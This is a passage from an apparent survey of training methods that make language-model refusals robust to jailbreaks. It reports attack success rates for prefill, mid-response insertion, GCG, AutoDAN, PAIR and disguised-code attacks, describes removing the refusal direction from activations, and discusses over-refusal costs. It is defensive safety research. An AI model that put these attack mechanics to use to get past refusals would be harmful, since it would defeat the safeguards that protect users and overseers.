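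The divergence from the base model also rose, to about 10 at early positions and 6 at later ones. Bach and colleagues interpret this as deeper alignment. But contrastive decoding by construction pushes the output away from the base model at every token, so the divergence would rise even if the model became no safer. The evidence for deeper alignment is therefore the prefill result, which covers only very short prefills.

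Running two models at once takes a lot of compute, so Bach and colleagues also built the penalty into training. Their method, targeted completion, penalises the squared scores of the 100 tokens that the base model ranks highest at each position of a harmful answer. It also trains the model to imitate a teacher that exaggerates the difference between the aligned and base models. A squared penalty pulls scores towards zero, so it has the odd effect of making tokens with negative scores more likely.

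With longer prefills than in the decoding test, the success rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the only model on which Bach and colleagues compare the two methods, it fell from 23.0% to 0.5%, but recovery examples lowered it almost as far, to 0.8%. There is little reason to prefer the more complicated method without the same comparison on the newer models, where prefills succeed much more often.

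### Training without the refusal direction

DeepRefusal, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, simulates an attack inside the model. During training, it randomly removes the refusal direction from the activations and still requires the model to refuse. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, removal turns an activation $h$ into

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

If an activation is (3, 2) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3.4, and removing it leaves (0.96, −0.72). This new activation has zero projection on the refusal direction, so the original refusal signal is no longer available from it to later layers. Training selects each layer for removal with probability $p$, then each token within a selected layer with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, removal affects about a quarter of all layer and token combinations. The training data also includes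 recovery examples that begin with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text.

Xie and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately on Llama-3-8B. Their results are the clearest evidence in this literature on the effects and limits of refusal depth across token positions.

| Training | Prefill | Requests hidden in code | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 58.8% | 62% |
| Recovery examples only | 3.0% | 46.7% | 50% |
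| Direction removal only | 83.7% | 5.2% | 50% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2% |

Recovery examples stopped prefills but not requests hidden in code. Removing the refusal direction stopped the code requests but had no effect on prefills. Refusal can therefore become deeper across token positions without becoming deeper across prompt variants, and vice versa. Stopping GCG took both defences, which makes sense because GCG changes the request in order to change the opening of the response.

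These results come from one model, and the benefit against code requests didn't carry over to all the others. Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduces attack success by about 95% overall, but Mistral-7B trained with it still let 73.5% of the code requests through, compared with 86.5% for the original model. General knowledge scores barely changed, but Llama-3-8B's score for multi-turn conversation dropped from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Ordinary refusal training had already lowered it to 6.27.

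### Harmful text at the worst position

Recovery examples teach a model to leave a harmful answer that began at the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues had shown that harmful text can also take over in the middle of a refusal, so they trained for that case. For each request, they consider 32 random positions in a refusal and insert the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each one. They then give each resulting text $\tau$ a score:

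$$\Phi(\tau) = H(\tau) - R(\tau)$$

$H$ is the average log-probability of the next part of the harmful answer. $R$ is the average log-probability of the most likely of four stock refusal openings. The model is most likely to continue the harmful answer at the position with the highest $\Phi$, so the training teaches it to return to the refusal from that position. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 25 and 100 harmful tokens.

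| Training | Prefill, 25 | Prefill, 100 | Insertion, 25 | Insertion, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Worst positions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on recovery examples removed about three quarters of the successful insertion attacks at 25 tokens, even though the training data contained no insertions. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless write that recovery examples transfer poorly to insertions. Worst-position training did better still on insertions and about as well on prefills. On Gemma-2-9B, however, 25-token prefills succeeded 13.8% of the time after worst-position training, compared with 7.1% after training on recovery examples.

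The comparison doesn't show that choosing the worst position helps, because the paper doesn't include a model trained on insertions at random positions, which might have done just as well. The training also rewards the model for writing the kind of refusal that the scoring looks for, since a response counts as safe if a stock refusal phrase appears within 50 tokens.

*PRESTO*, a method from *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026), instead trains the model to attend less to a harmful prefill. This fits Kwon's finding that blocking attention to the prefill brings back some refusals. The paper also raises a measurement problem: a refusal can be the most likely continuation while harmful continuations remain highly ranked. On a harder version of the prefill test that accounts for this, PRESTO improved the average safety score of recovery-trained models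 by up to 4.7 times, though that ratio doesn't show how much harmful help the models still gave.

In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to guide the revision of all the tokens in a draft response together, so their method can still correct a bad opening. They argue that this produces deep alignment. The experiments with diffusion models are a reason for caution, because those models also fill in a response out of order, yet a short agreeable phrase at the start still defeated most of their refusals.

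### Whether the gains reach reworded requests

Training on recovery examples alone has protected models poorly against reworded requests. It didn't consistently help against code or human-written disguises, and on Llama-3-8B it lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by only one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues found that AutoDAN, which evolves fluent disguises for a request, succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B and 92% against the original.

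In Zhao and colleagues' tests, recovery training lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 19.8% to 13.6% on Llama-3-8B and from 9.8% to 2.0% on Gemma-2-2B. The rates before recovery training are so far below Zhang and colleagues' 92% that the two groups can't have run equally strong tests. AutoDAN also searches for disguises that make the model more likely to open its reply agreeably, so a model that recovers from such openings could resist some disguised requests without recognising the disguise.

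Methods that do more than add recovery examples have better results, but it is often unclear which part of the method causes the improvement. W-DOOR reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Gemma-2-2B from 55.4% to 34.7%, while training on recovery examples reduced it only to 50.5%. The extra weighting seems to matter, because the same method without it reduced the rate only to 52.5%. Lyu and colleagues tested their worst-position model against PAIR and TAP, in which another model keeps rewriting the request. Compared with the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate fell from 7.5% to 1.0% with PAIR and from 5.5% to 1.0% with TAP. But they made no other comparison, and training on the same refusals without any insertions might have produced the same drop.

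Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, explain failures on disguised requests differently. They argue that models reject harmful requests without reasoning about them, so they miss the harm when the wording is indirect. If they are right, teaching a model to stop midway through an answer wouldn't help much with these requests, because the model would first have to recognise the harm. The harm might become obvious as the answer goes on, but by then the user would have part of the answer.

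### The cost in harmless refusals

Recovery examples don't seem to make models much more likely to refuse harmless requests. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the refusal rate on XSTest was 40.9% for the original Llama-3-8B and 39.6% after recovery training. W-DOOR raised it to 44.0%. The original model's rate is surprisingly high, but 200 of XSTest's 450 requests are harmful, and if the rates include them, many of the refusals were correct. A copying error is also possible, because W-DOOR has the same rate on both models tested, to three decimal places, and so does the version without weighting.

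Xie and colleagues found that recovery examples reduced over-refusal in Llama-3-8B from 39.5% with ordinary refusal training to 20.0%. Removing the refusal direction raised it again, to 23.5% at $p = 0.3$, 28.5% at $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% at $p = 1$. Most of the protection against code requests was already present at $p = 0.3$, where only 0.8% succeeded, but GCG still succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 2% at $p = 0.5$. A developer who cares mainly about disguised requests could therefore choose a lower $p$ and refuse fewer harmless requests.

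Even these over-refusal rates may be too low. The training data included 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark, and the 200 test prompts came from the same two sources. The prompts didn't overlap, but the model had been trained on the same kinds of alarming wording. Prompts from a benchmark not used in training would be a fairer test.

Lyu and colleagues report no over-refusal rates, and Bach and colleagues report none in their main results. Some of the largest drops in attack success could therefore come partly from models refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

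Zhao and colleagues suspect that when harmful answers are cut at random points, the beginnings sometimes contain nothing harmful yet, so training on them would teach a model to abandon harmless text. A control test with prefilled harmless answers could detect this, unlike XSTest, whose requests come without prefills.
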